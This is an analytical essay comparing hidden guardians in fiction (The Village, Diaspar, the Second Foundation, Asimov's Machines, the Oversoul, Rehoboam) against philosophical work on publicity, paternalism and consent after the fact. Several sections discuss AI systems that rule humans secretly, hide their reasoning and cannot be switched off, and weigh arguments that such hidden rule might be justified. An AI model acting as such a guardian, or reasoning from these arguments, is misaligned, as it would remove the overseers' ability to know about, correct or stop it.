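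The elders tell the children that dangerous creatures live in the woods. The villagers keep watch from towers, light oil lamps along the boundary and ban the colour red, which supposedly attracts the creatures. After a boy dies of an illness, a young man called Lucius Hunt asks to fetch medicine from "the towns", and the elders refuse. He goes a little way into the woods anyway. Soon afterwards, elders dressed as the creatures enter the village at night and leave red marks on the doors.

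In The Truman Show, Christof needs thousands of cameras to keep one man in, while the elders in The Village need only a few costumes because the villagers are frightened enough to guard the boundary themselves. Their fear also protects the secret, since anyone who might discover the truth by walking through the woods is too scared to try.

### What Ivy knows

Noah Percy, a young man with a developmental disability, stabs Lucius out of jealousy. Lucius is engaged to Edward's blind daughter, Ivy, and will die without medicine. Edward defies the other elders and lets Ivy go to get it.

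Edward tells Ivy that the creatures are a "farce" but also, according to Disney Wiki, that they are based on legends. He doesn't tell her what year it is. The elders have kept their secret from the two young men who go with her, so the men still believe in the creatures and soon run away, leaving Ivy, who is blind, alone in the forest. When something attacks her, she can't be sure that it isn't a real creature, because of the legends, and she tricks it into falling down a hole. It was Noah in one of the costumes, and she doesn't know that she has killed him.

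Ivy climbs the wall around the reserve and meets a ranger, who gets her the medicine. The kindness in his voice surprises her and counts against the elders, who have taught her that people in the towns are wicked. She is the only person brought up in the village who gets to compare it with the outside, and she can base that comparison only on a short talk with one man.

Ivy goes back because Lucius is dying, and she would have gone back to him in almost any village, so we can't infer much from her return about whether she approves of how the elders run this one. But she does help keep their secret. She says nothing to her frightened companions, and she brings home the news that she has killed a creature, which is better evidence for the monsters than the elders could have invented. The film ends before she has to decide what to tell Lucius.

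Margaret Peterson Haddix's children's novel *Running Out of Time* (1995) has a similar plot to *The Village*. Jessie thinks she lives in a village in 1840, but she learns that it is really the 1990s and leaves to get medicine for sick children. Unlike Ivy, she knows the real date before she leaves, and she tells the press the secret.

### Why the elders carry on

Edward comforts Noah's parents by saying that their son's death will let the elders keep the story going, and the others agree. They do so just after the violence they had fled has reached the village, where one young man has stabbed another and no doctor can treat the wound properly.

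The elders might reply that the towns are still worse. They are the only people in the village who have lived in both places, so they can at least compare them. But they met because each had lost someone to murder, so as a group they will have an unusually dark view of the outside world. People who had lived happily in the same towns had no reason to join them. The elders have also stayed away from the towns for more than twenty years and made sure that nobody can correct them.

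Edward has a practical reason for trusting Ivy. He reminds the others that they won't live forever, and that people like Ivy and Lucius will have to keep the village going. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *The Village* calls the settlement a generation-long experiment in utopian living, and to last longer, it will need new elders. The current elders will have to tell some of their children the secret, and will naturally pick those who seem likely to keep it. In another thirty years, everyone who knows about the hoax may support it, because the elders told nobody else.

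### A city that planned for its own discovery

In *The City and the Stars*, set at least two and a half billion years from now, a Central Computer makes the bodies of the people of Diaspar and stores their minds between lives. They are all terrified of leaving the city, so no one has to dress up as a monster to keep them there. They believe that alien Invaders once drove humanity back to Earth and let it survive on condition that it never left. Vanderbilt University's *Diaspar* quotes an explanation from late in the novel that the city's creators "redesigned the human spirit", removing ambition and the fiercer passions so that people would be content. According to TV Tropes, the city's records go back only to its founding, because the founders wanted to hide why they had cut it off.

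Alvin has no past lives and isn't afraid. He is a Unique, one of the rare exceptions the designers planned for. He finds a sealed underground railway that takes him to Lys, a green country whose telepathic people still grow old and die. Later he travels into space and learns that the Invaders are a myth. Humans had helped create an artificial intellect that went mad and devastated the galaxy, and the ancestors of the people of Diaspar and Lys had withdrawn from the rest of the universe.

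The Arisians, the Second Foundation and Christof all worked to prevent exposure, while the founders of Diaspar made it possible, which counts in the founders' favour. They seem to have allowed for the possibility that they were wrong, or that their reasons might one day no longer apply, and they didn't leave the decision entirely to the machine. The founders of Harmony also left a way out, but only the Oversoul could open it.

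The plan had worked badly, however. Fourteen Uniques left before Alvin, and none returned from Lys, whose people also wanted to stay hidden. They tell Alvin that he will be free to choose, but then plan to keep him too, and he escapes only with a robot's help. Nobody in Diaspar knew that the Uniques were supposed to bring back the truth, so nobody checked on the plan or noticed that it had failed.

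Clarke includes another secret with an end date. The robot once belonged to a religious leader, the Master, who used science to fake miracles and forbade the robot to reveal anything until his "Great Ones" returned. The Central Computer gets around the order by faking their return. The Master could have said that he, too, had arranged for the truth to come out, but he had no reason to expect the event he tied it to, so the arrangement gave people little assurance that they would ever learn the truth.

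### Whether a planned rebel can judge

The city's designers planned Alvin's curiosity as well as everyone else's fear, so his leaving doesn't show that they were wrong to keep the others in. They also planned for Khedron, who helps him. Khedron is the city's Jester, an official troublemaker they included because they thought a perfectly ordered society would stagnate. According to the Vanderbilt page, he often resents the designers for still being able to move him "like a puppet across their stage", though they may have allowed for that resentment too.

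Alvin's discovery matters more than his reason for looking. The people of Diaspar can check it by visiting Lys or questioning its inhabitants, and what they learn doesn't depend on how Alvin was designed. Ivy, by contrast, has only her father's word for most of what she discovers, and nothing she could show Lucius.

Jeserac, Alvin's elderly tutor, also learns to leave the city by the end. Vanderbilt University's *Spirited Simulacrum* takes this to mean that the human spirit is innate and that nobody can program it out of existence. Jeserac does show that people can overcome their fear of leaving, but he needs a saga, a kind of artificial dream, in which the city's founder explains what he did to its people. Without the saga and Alvin's discoveries, Jeserac would probably have stayed in Diaspar for the rest of that life and all the later ones.

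### Who agreed, and what leaving costs

The village elders gave better consent than anyone in Seahaven or Diaspar, because they knew everything, chose the village themselves and could go back. Their children, like the later generations on Harmony, never had this choice. In Seahaven, the actors agreed to take part and can resign, but Truman was never asked for his consent.

Diaspar is harder to judge because its people keep coming back to life. If some of them agreed to the founding, a person living in the city now might be one of them, and nobody could object that an ancestor had agreed on his behalf. But the founders also removed the desires that might have made him change his mind, so his continued acceptance doesn't count as agreeing again.

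Leaving also gets harder the longer a guardian keeps people in. Truman walks out into a world where he knows only Sylvia, although everybody knows his face. A twenty-year-old villager who climbed the wall and stayed outside would have no papers, no money that shops would accept and a nineteenth-century education. Christof and the elders could truthfully say that throwing these people out would be cruel, but only because they had left them so unprepared.

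The show ends when Truman leaves Seahaven, so nobody is left to guide. In the village, everyone else stays ignorant, and the next time a child falls ill, someone will have to go out for medicine as Ivy did. The people of Diaspar all learn the truth, whether or not they want to. Khedron is so alarmed that he retreats into the memory banks to wait for a later life. In *Against the Fall of Night*, the shorter version that Clarke first published in 1948, the city's council responds to Alvin's discovery by closing the railway and ordering the Keeper of the Records to delete every reference to Lys.

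In *The City and the Stars*, Alvin exposes the founders' secret without asking anyone in Diaspar, but the people who want to stay there can. He stays on Earth and tries to bring the planet back to life. His ship could take him anywhere in the galaxy, but he sends it off with the robot to look for the humans who left.

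## Whether rule that had to be hidden can be justified in the open

The founders of Diaspar arranged for somebody to find out what they had done, so they presumably thought their reasons could bear inspection. Most guardians make no such arrangement. One argument against them, the publicity argument, doesn't depend on how well they rule:

1. Rule over people is legitimate only if they can assess its justification.
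2. People can't assess the justification of a rule they don't know about.
3. So hidden rule is illegitimate for as long as it stays hidden, however good its results.

The argument is about deserved legitimacy. It requires only that people be able to assess the justification, even if they get it wrong or never try. The second premise also covers a visible guardian with a hidden purpose. The Overlords' subjects could judge the peace and prosperity they saw, but not the plan to prepare their children for the Overmind.

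Most of the dispute is over the first premise, and one reason to accept it is accountability. The Blog of the APA (2026), run by the American Philosophical Association, discusses the Polish leaders who helped with a secret American programme for transferring prisoners. They thought Poland needed its alliance with the United States for protection from Russia. The post grants that a state may sometimes need secrecy, but points out that people can't hold officials to account without knowing what the officials are doing and why. Polish voters could still remove their government for other reasons, but nobody on Harmony can vote out the Oversoul.

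### Kant's test and Rawls's condition

In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule the person is acting on, is incompatible with being made public. He reasoned that if people have to hide a maxim because everybody would be bound to oppose it, the reason must be that it threatens everybody with injustice. One of his examples is a large state that wants to annex a small one lying across its territory. It can't announce this plan, because the other small states would unite against it.

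Kant's publicity test is a thought experiment, so nobody has to publish the maxim being tested. The test can show that a maxim is unjust but not that it is just, because, as Kant noticed, a ruler with overwhelming power doesn't need to conceal his plans. This makes the test oddly easy for the strongest guardians to pass. The Second Foundation fails it because an angry galaxy could hunt down a small group of psychologists. The builders of Clarke's monoliths had so little to fear that they broadcast their ban on landing on Europa to all of humanity.

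Kant also used the test against rebels, who must hide their plot while the ruler can openly threaten to execute the ringleaders. Poole's committee had to hide its viruses from the monolith, but few readers would conclude that this made the plan unjust.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives a simpler counterexample. If the police announce the day they will raid the mafia, the mafia will hide, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The police can still make their maxim public by stating it more generally, as a rule that they keep the dates of raids secret.

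Less respectable secrets can pass in the same way. The entry describes hypothetical courts that aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people accept verdicts more readily when they think they're just. The courts couldn't announce that, but they might safely announce that an institution may hide one legitimate goal behind another when this works best. Karellen could have described his government of Earth in the same words. Kant doesn't say how general a maxim should be, so a guardian can word its own generally enough to pass.

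The legal philosopher David Luban suggests a revision, which the entry finds sound. If publicity would defeat a plan, that counts against the plan only if it would fail at least partly for morally good reasons. This counts against a plan to conquer small states, which have a good reason to unite against the conqueror, but not against a plan to arrest the mafia, who have no good reason to escape.

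In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) requires a society's principles of justice to be public. He imagines people choosing these principles without knowing what place they will have in the society. They must assume that everyone will know the principles just as they would if they had all agreed to them, and must consider the effects of this knowledge.

Rawls cites Kant's appendix, but Kant asks whether a maxim could survive being known, whereas Rawls holds that in a just society people actually know the principles behind its institutions and know that everyone else does too. If everyone on Terminus had privately worked out who was guiding them, but each thought he was the only one, none of them could discuss it with the others or organise a protest. Rawls later added two conditions that the Seldon Plan would fail: citizens should also know the general facts on which the principles rest,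 and the full justification should be available to anyone who wants to look.

Rawls's condition applies to basic principles, so a just government could still hide the date of a raid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several arguments for a condition like this. One is about stability: people support institutions they can see are just. This argument is weak against a hidden guardian like the Oversoul, which lasted forty million years without anybody's informed support. In another, citizens are like the members of an orchestra, who lose something if they can't hear one another play.

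The publicity argument that applies most directly to hidden guardians starts from the premise that people have a strong interest in understanding and freely endorsing the rules they live under. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, doubt that this interest is so strong. Anyone who shares their doubt can reject this premise, or at least think that good enough results could outweigh the interest.

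### Sidgwick's secret morality

Utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick drew the awkward conclusion that an action might do good if kept secret but harm if done openly, because its consequences include what other people do when they hear about it.

Sidgwick compares lying with celibacy. It would be a disaster if everybody were celibate, but a society can openly approve of celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway. If it openly approved of people who lied whenever they liked, the feeling that keeps most people honest would fade. A utilitarian who finds a rare lie that does more good than harm may therefore be right to tell it but wrong to recommend it. Sidgwick adds, in a published book, that the opinion that secrecy can make an action right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

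Sidgwick was writing about exceptions to moral rules, not about secret governments. He thought such cases were rare and would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians. He also saw the danger of secrecy, because people already like to hide what they do wrong, and public disapproval can't restrain actions that the public never hears about.

But if the argument justifies a lie, it is hard to see why it wouldn't justify a hidden ruler. A guardian that does more good in hiding than in the open should then hide and keep its reasons for hiding secret. The Second Foundation comes close to this when it doesn't tell even its own students that people would resent it.

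Bernard Williams called this sort of view "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors. A governor could run a country on principles he would never have thought of explaining to its inhabitants. Williams objected to dividing people into a few who know the real morality and a majority they manage with a simpler one, and his objection would hold even if the few governed well.

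In *Secrecy in Consequentialism*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick's view that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to advocate in public. They think this explains how people can have good reason to accept consequentialism, the view that only results matter, while disapproving of some of its implications. The disapproval may be useful even when the action was right.

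In *Publicity in morality*, a reply to their paper, the philosopher Brad Hooker notes that they accept that there are strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. So they could reject most hidden guardians because secrecy usually lets mistakes go uncorrected. But unlike Williams, they couldn't reject a guardian simply for being hidden.

Secret morality also makes it harder to believe anyone who practises it. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan says an interview with Singer confirmed his suspicion that Singer was telling a "noble lie". Caplan thinks Singer praises rich donors who give much less than Singer's principles require because he doesn't want to put people off giving. Whether or not Caplan is right, Singer can't easily refute him with a denial, because he has defended secret morality.

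An exposed guardian can't justify its rule just by explaining its reasons. If it lied for years because lying was good for people, it would presumably also give them whatever explanation was good for them to hear. The explanation may be true, but a false one would have been just as reassuring. To judge it, people need evidence that the guardian doesn't control, such as what the people of Diaspar can see for themselves when they visit Lys.

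### Secrecy that people approve in public

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson takes a position between Kant and Sidgwick. He writes, in a line quoted in *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, that some of the best reasons for secrecy come from the same democratic values that count against it. The secret ballot, for example, protects voters from employers and landlords. Some policies that citizens want would also stop working if officials published every detail. Thompson would let officials keep such secrets if citizens can openly debate and approve the policy of keeping them.

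A town can vote to send inspectors into restaurants without warning. The owners don't know when the inspectors will come, but everybody knows about the inspections and can argue about whether they should happen. Residents can also read the results and repeal the policy.

Approving the policy doesn't prevent officials from abusing it. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), Rahul Sagar argues that voters can't use elections to oversee a government unless they have a right to the information they need to judge it. The restaurant inspectors could take bribes for years if nobody saw their reports. Somebody outside the inspectorate has to check their work, or the town has to publish the details later.

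Thompson's solution seems to exclude a guardian whose existence is secret, because nobody can vote on a policy they have never heard of. But governments sometimes have public permission to keep the existence of things secret. Under American law, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds a document. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule like this could survive publicity as long as people can discuss the legitimate grounds for secrecy and independent checks are in place.

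A planet could pass a similar law, allowing a guardian to operate without anyone confirming that it exists, as long as the guardian kept to certain purposes and a court saw its records. The founders of Harmony might have tried this by telling their descendants that something might be limiting what they could think about, and giving some of them the means to inspect it. None of the guardians in these stories asks for such a law, and most would have trouble accepting the court's oversight.

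### What exposure does to the reasons for hiding

Guardians hide to spare people's feelings, to keep a method working or to avoid resistance, and exposure affects each of these reasons differently.

A guardian that hid to spare people's feelings loses that reason for secrecy once they know, and it can carry on openly if they let it. Calvin thought the Machines kept quiet partly to protect human pride, but the steel mills would have run just as well if everybody had heard her theory. The guardian may also have misjudged how people would feel. Poole, for example, took the news about the monolith quite cheerfully. If people are humiliated, they probably care about running their own affairs, and a guardian that knew this had a reason not to take over.

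When a method depends on secrecy, exposing it can destroy the good that justified the secrecy. If psychohistory works only on people who don't know its predictions, the Second Foundation could have had an excellent justification that stopped holding once everyone read it. The Second Foundation could then stop its work, make people forget, or convince them that it no longer existed, which is what it chose. Thompson's approach fits this reason for secrecy best, because people can vote to keep a method secret while still knowing who uses it.

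Exposure does the most damage to a guardian that hid because it expected people to resist, since now they can, if they still have the power. Their resistance doesn't prove that the guardian was wrong, though. The Culture hid its support for reform on Chel. On Luban's view, if the high castes would have resisted in order to go on mistreating their servants, that doesn't count against the Culture, any more than the mafia's wish to escape a raid counts against the raid. But the low castes might have had a good reason to object to foreigners arranging who would lead them, and the Culture couldn't find out without telling them.

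A guardian with several reasons for hiding tends to mention the ones that flatter it. To find out which reason matters most, people can ask whether the guardian would still have hidden without the others. The First Speaker more or less says that the Second Foundation would have, to avoid the public's resentment.

### A known guardian that nobody can stop

Exposure removes one of the publicity argument's objections, because people can now begin to assess the guardian. Even if they approve, they still had no chance to assess it while it was hidden. Raz and the political philosopher Philip Pettit disagree about how far exposure helps justify the guardian's rule from then on.

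Raz set out his view of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a captain wants to bring her ship into a harbour full of sandbanks, and a local pilot knows where they are. She has her own reasons to avoid the sandbanks, and she will do better by following his instructions than by judging for herself. This normally gives the pilot authority over her steering. She should follow his instructions rather than weigh them against her own guesses, since weighing them would lose her much of the benefit of his knowledge. His authority covers only matters where following him helps her in this way, so it doesn't extend to whom she marries. Raz later added that for some decisions, it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly, and that an authority's subjects must be able to know that it has authority.

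Now suppose the pilot never comes aboard, and moves the buoys at night so that she steers safely without knowing he exists. She gets into the harbour just as well, but she isn't following anybody's directions, and he has no authority over her in Raz's sense. If she finds out, he can come aboard and start giving instructions. On Raz's account, then, exposure can turn a guardian that only steered people into one they have good reason to obey, at least where it knows better and where getting the answer right matters more than choosing for themselves.

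Pettit is concerned with power that a guardian has but may never use. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is dominated, and therefore unfree, if somebody else can interfere in her choices at will, even if he is too kind to do it. He later illustrated this with Nora, the heroine of Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes. But the law and custom of the time allow him to stop her whenever he wants, so she depends on his good mood.

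Interference isn't domination if the person it affects controls it. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and they were carrying out his wishes when they ignored his pleas to let him go. Elections and courts can give citizens some control over a government. But learning exactly what the law allows Torvald to do gives Nora no control over him, and it may even make her more careful not to annoy him.

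Suppose the Machines had published all their reasoning in 2052, independent experts had confirmed it, and nobody could switch the Machines off. Raz could accept their authority over steel production, because people would do better by following them and would know it. If the Machines started to give bad advice, they would lose their right to obedience but keep their power. Pettit would say that the Machines dominated everybody from the start. On his view, people who can only hope that their ruler stays good are in Nora's position, even if they have good reason to hope.

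The First Law only partly answers Pettit's objection to the Machines. Unlike Torvald, who could become cruel tomorrow, the Machines can't act against people's interests. But Pettit wrote in 1997 that power isn't arbitrary if something forces it to follow the interests and ideas of those it affects, and the First Law doesn't force the Machines to follow people's ideas. Calvin said that the Machines might lead humanity to a kind of society it would resist. In his later work, Pettit put more weight on whether people control the power themselves, and nobody in 2052 can amend the First Law in a working Machine.

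Raz's defenders can reply that a public able to switch off the Machines might do so in a panic and bring on the economic disaster that Byerley feared. People who prefer safety might reasonably accept a guardian that they can't stop, as long as they can see that it is reliable. But they would have to be right about its reliability for as long as it lasts, because they couldn't stop it if they changed their minds. A public that kept the switch might use it disastrously, but could also turn the Machines off if it found that it had misjudged them.

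## Whether consent after exposure makes hidden rule legitimate

People who discover a hidden guardian may be glad of it, even if they can't stop it. If they say so, they give after-the-fact consent, approval given only once they learn what the guardian has done to them. A hidden guardian can't get any other kind of consent, because asking beforehand would reveal it.

### The parent's wager

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), modeled this kind of consent on how parents treat their children. He uses "paternalism" to mean, roughly, interfering with a person's liberty solely for that person's own good. Children are bad at putting off pleasures and can come to lasting harm, so their parents may, and sometimes must, restrict them. But the parents are betting that the child will one day see that they were right. Dworkin calls this future-oriented consent because it depends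 on what the child will come to welcome.

Dworkin doesn't let governments make the same wager on adults. Other philosophers had argued that many adults, like children, lack knowledge or self-control, so overruling them isn't really interference if it only does what they would do if they were fully rational. Dworkin thinks nothing is gained by pretending that this isn't interference. Susan Calvin comes close to the argument he rejects when she says that people would resist whatever is best for them.

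For adults, Dworkin looks for consent in advance, as when Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast. Voters can also accept that an elected government will sometimes protect them from their own ignorance or weak will, which Dworkin compares to taking out insurance. He admits that this is close to signing a blank cheque, so he puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and requires them to use the least restrictive method, even at great expense. The people of Terminus never gave the Second Foundation this kind of advance consent.

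Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) bases a fuller theory on actual consent. A paternalistic act seems to violate a person's right to be left alone, but she can waive that right, before or after the act, because it is hers. Since the consent must be actual, a guardian cannot justify the act merely by claiming that a rational person would have agreed.

Later consent is most plausible as a justification in an example from John Stuart Mill. An officer sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, has no time to warn him, and pulls him back. Eric Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, thinks we approve of the officer because the man almost certainly won't mind once he learns the bridge is unsafe.

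### Gratitude and permission

Tziporah Kasachkoff's 1994 paper "Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?" raises a common objection to the idea that gratitude can justify paternalism. Chwang points out that this idea is slightly different from Dworkin's, since Dworkin never mentioned gratitude. But the objection is a good one against any guardian that uses its subjects' gratitude to justify its rule.

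Chwang discusses a case in which a gang knocks a man out, so he misses a plane that explodes and kills everyone on board. The man is grateful that it happened, but he never gave the gang permission and can still want them punished. In Chwang's own example, a prankster throws somebody's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside the bag. The owner can be delighted and still demand that the prankster pay for the bag.

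Chwang therefore separates consent from gratitude. He takes consenting to something to mean not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. People can consent without being pleased, as when someone agrees to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant but would have preferred her own. A low-caste Chelgrian who survived the civil war might be pleased without consenting, if he is very glad that the Culture helped a reformer into office but still thinks it owes him something for his dead children.

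Gratitude is mostly about how things turned out. If a man bets his neighbour's savings at the races without asking and doubles them, she will probably be happy to have the money, but she may also change her lock so that he can't do it again.

### Acting first and asking later

Like the man at the races, who had to bet before he knew the result, a guardian has to act before knowing whether the person will consent. In *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), Donald Van De Veer objected to Carter's theory. He argued that people have a right until they give it up, so it is mysterious how consent on Friday could remove a right they had on Monday. He later added that lightning might kill the person on Wednesday, before she could consent, so whether the guardian had acted rightly would depend on chance.

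Chwang replies that consent in advance has the same weakness. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but somebody tricks the surgeon into believing that she agreed. The surgeon operated without consent if we judge him by the facts, but he did nothing wrong if we judge him by what he had good reason to believe. We can judge later consent by either standard too, as long as we judge earlier consent by the same one.

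This seems right about the bridge, where the officer has excellent evidence of consent because hardly anyone wants to fall into a river. Hidden guardians often have weaker evidence. The First Speaker's best evidence was that people would say no, at least until the Plan had prepared them to say yes. If actual consent is required instead, most of the people on Harmony never gave it, because they died before anyone could ask them.

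The officer also had no time to warn the man, while the Oversoul had forty million years.

Some philosophers give later consent less weight. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* supposes, in the same bridge example, that the man condemns us for stopping him. It argues that we were still right to do it, so his consent wasn't necessary. On this view, later approval is at most a sign that the interference was reasonable. But the argument is about people whose decisions are badly impaired, for example by not knowing that a bridge is broken, or by fear. Glanville Williams, whom the page cites, observed that men often agreed to duels only for fear of being called cowards. Villafranca was a competent engineer, and a guardian that wants to steer competent people needs their consent more than the officer at the bridge does.

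### When the guardian produced the approval

Parents who win Dworkin's wager have usually influenced the result, because they raised the person who decides it. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, stated the general worry as the critical theory principle. If people accept a justification for coercive power only because that power made them accept it, their acceptance doesn't count. Ugur Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains the fault as a kind of circular reasoning, in which people trust their rulers because of what those rulers taught them.

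Chwang gives a person's opinion before brainwashing more weight than their opinion after it. This rule easily settles the case of Homir Munn, who set out to find the Second Foundation and came home certain that it didn't exist. But it can't settle Arcadia Darell's case, because she was brainwashed too young to have any earlier opinions.

Parents and teachers also start shaping people's beliefs early. If that were enough to make a person's approval worthless, nobody's approval of anything would count, including approval of this principle. Williams knew this and thought the real difficulty was deciding when power has "produced" an acceptance in the relevant sense. Chwang would look at how the belief came about. He says brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, while the man at the bridge still uses his own judgment to decide whether he minds. Chwang admits he leaves the details vague.

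Williams had tried to draw the line in an earlier book, with a test that Glen Newey also discusses in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*. The test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Most children learn arithmetic because the law makes them go to school, but they don't stop believing in it when they find this out. Their teachers had little to gain from teaching false sums, and the lessons showed them how to check the answers. The case is different if a school teaches its pupils that the headmaster deserves his large salary, because he gains from the belief and the pupils may have no way to check it except by asking him.

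However, asking whether people keep a belief after learning where it came from gives the wrong answer in the worst cases. The Mule's subject who knew that he was enslaved stayed loyal because the Mule had made sure he would. So people also need a good reason, independent of the guardian's word, for keeping the belief, and somebody whose mind the guardian hasn't influenced should be able to follow that reason.

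Aytac thinks the principle excludes too much for Williams's purposes. People may support a government because its treatment of outsiders gives them a shared identity. The government's power has then produced their support without coercing them. The Culture could be an example. If Heath is right that Contact gives the Culture's citizens a sense of purpose, part of their loyalty comes from what Contact does to people like the Chelgrians. Aytac would call this a bias and deny that anyone is dominating the citizens, and he wants to narrow the principle accordingly. That may be the right way to decide whether the Minds dominate their own people. But the citizens' approval is still a poor reason for anyone, including a Chelgrian, to think well of Contact.

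### Three tests

These objections suggest three tests for approval that comes after exposure.

1. The guided know the relevant facts. They know what the guardian did, why, and roughly what would have happened otherwise.
2. They can refuse with effect. On Chwang's account, to consent is to give up a claim, and people who couldn't have pressed the claim anyway aren't giving up much.
3. The guardian didn't manufacture their approval.

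The table applies the tests to five characters. Byerley and Truman don't approve of the hidden rule, but the tests also show how much their reactions should count.

| Character | Knows the facts? | Can refuse with effect? | Is the reaction the character's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byerley, who is horrified | Partly: he has Calvin's guess, and the Machine won't explain itself. | No: Calvin expects the Machines to deal with any opponent. | Probably: the Machines had no use for his horror, if Calvin is right that they wanted to spare people's feelings. |
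| Trevize, who approves | Partly: he chooses first and finds Daneel only later. | Doubtful: he could have named one of the Foundations, but Daneel might have waited for another man. | Doubtful: the Gaians say that his mind is untouched, but Brin suspects the robots of raising him to agree. |
| Nafai, who helps | Partly: the Oversoul controls the Index, his main source on Earth's past. | Partly: the Oversoul needs him, but some of its plan for the voyage goes ahead after he refuses. | Doubtful: the Oversoul bred him to hear its messages. |
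| Ivy, who goes home and keeps quiet | No: her father hasn't told her what year it is. | Hardly: Lucius will die if she stays away. | Doubtful: the elders taught her that people in the towns are wicked. |
| Truman, who leaves | Yes: he knows that the town is a set and that Christof runs it. | Yes: the programme ends when he walks out. | Yes: Christof spent thirty years trying to make him stay. |

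Truman is the only character who passes all three tests, and he refuses, though Christof had just nearly drowned him. Nafai's answer might have meant more if the Oversoul had given him the Index and let him study it before asking. The Oversoul could also have asked Shedemei, who had little wish to please it.

Even if Trevize had passed all three tests, he could have waived only his own complaints, not those of a farmer on some distant planet.

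A guardian that got everyone's approval, and passed the tests with each of them, would have permission to carry on, and nobody would be demanding compensation. But the publicity argument would still apply to the years when it was hidden. Van De Veer would say that it had no right to rule in those years and that people have now decided to overlook it. Chwang might answer that their consent covers the earlier years as well. The disagreement may not matter much in practice for people who are still alive, but it matters for everyone who died before exposure, because they can't overlook the hidden rule.

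### Whether anger is better evidence

Anger at a guardian can fail the same tests as gratitude, so people who reject a guardian are not automatically more trustworthy than people who thank it, even though guardians usually want thanks.

The rioters in *Westworld* had never heard Serac's case for Rehoboam, and the Chelgrian plotters wanted to get their friends into heaven as well as punish the Culture. It can also be hard to speak up for a guardian in the middle of a riot. People may reject a guardian because they are afraid of looking like slaves, much as reluctant duellists fought to avoid looking like cowards.

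Someone can also manipulate the anger. Toran Darell had good reason to hate being controlled, but the Second Foundation used his hatred to fake its own destruction. A guardian's rivals may also exploit people's anger. Dolores chose what to send the rioters and had her own plans for Rehoboam. The third test should therefore cover anyone with a stake in the answer, including the people who expose the guardian.

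Badly informed anger is therefore no better than badly informed gratitude as evidence of whether a guardian ruled well. But people don't have to earn the right to withhold consent. If a patient refuses an operation because she has confused it with a different one, her doctor should explain the mistake, but he can't disregard her refusal and operate. He wouldn't have proper permission if she agreed because of a misunderstanding, either. Rehoboam didn't have the rioters' consent, whether they were wise or foolish. Dworkin similarly argues that the authorities have to show that a legal restriction prevents serious harm, rather than citizens having to show that what they were doing was safe.

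People also change their minds. Kasachkoff asked what we should say if somebody is grateful for an intervention but regrets it later, after her values have changed again. Clarrissa Kinnison goes through something like this during one breakfast. Chwang replies that people waver before an intervention too, so the problem isn't specific to later consent. He cites Joel Feinberg's view that we should go by the decision a person made most voluntarily. Most of the guided probably don't make their most voluntary decision on the day of exposure, whether they celebrate or riot.

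Dworkin proposes a waiting period for people who want to end their lives, because fear or depression may pass and the decision can't be reversed. People who discover a hidden guardian could use one too. Caleb could have ordered Rehoboam to stop interfering for a year while people read Serac's argument and calmed down, but he had it erase itself. Trevize deliberated only after he had chosen Galaxia.

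The guardian would have to leave people alone during the wait, and they would need a way to make sure it did. On Terminus, that would probably mean running Darell's Mental Static device for the whole year.

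## How the needs of storytelling shape the reaction

Authors need conflict, surprise and an ending, and these needs can determine how a character reacts to a guardian before the author has asked how a real person would react. The people of Terminus would probably make a better decision about the Second Foundation if they ran Darell's device for a year while they read the evidence and thought it over, but few readers would want a novel about that.

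### Calm people make dull stories

Stories about exposure leave out every guardian that keeps its secret, so they may make exposure look more likely than it is. A guardian that people find and calmly accept is nearly as hard to write about as one they never find. "The Evitable Conflict" comes closest to such a story, and Asimov Reviews calls it weak and largely uninteresting, with no action, no movement and a general sense of ennui. Asimov did get it published, but much of its tension comes from Byerley, who doesn't accept the Machines calmly.

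Asimov had a similar worry when he reread the Foundation trilogy in 1981, for the first time in thirty years. He recalls in his introduction to *The Foundation Trilogy* that he kept waiting for something to happen, found only thoughts and conversations, and nearly gave his publisher's money back. Then he came across a remark by the critic James Gunn, who attributed the trilogy's appeal to its "permutations and reversals of ideas".

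A story about a guardian can do without fights if it keeps surprising the reader. But the need for surprise also distorts how characters react. If a guardian told people the whole truth at once and they believed it, the author would have no reversal left for later. So Darell's triumph has to turn out to be what the guardians wanted, and the Second Foundation has to discover a guardian of its own.

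Banks says most people in the Culture are having a brilliant time, which would be boring to read about, so he writes about the edges, where the explosions are (*In conversation with David Conyers*, 2011). He told io9 that he often takes the viewpoint of somebody who distrusts or opposes the Culture, because books that only praised it would bore readers. His essay about the Culture has no vengeful widowers, and, as *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks's Culture Novels* (2017) points out, it didn't need an interesting plot.

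Banks told the researcher Jude Roberts in an interview (2014) that the war on Chel was a nearly unique failure. Someone who had read only *The Player of Games* and *Look to Windward* would have seen one intervention work and one go wrong, and might guess that half of them fail.

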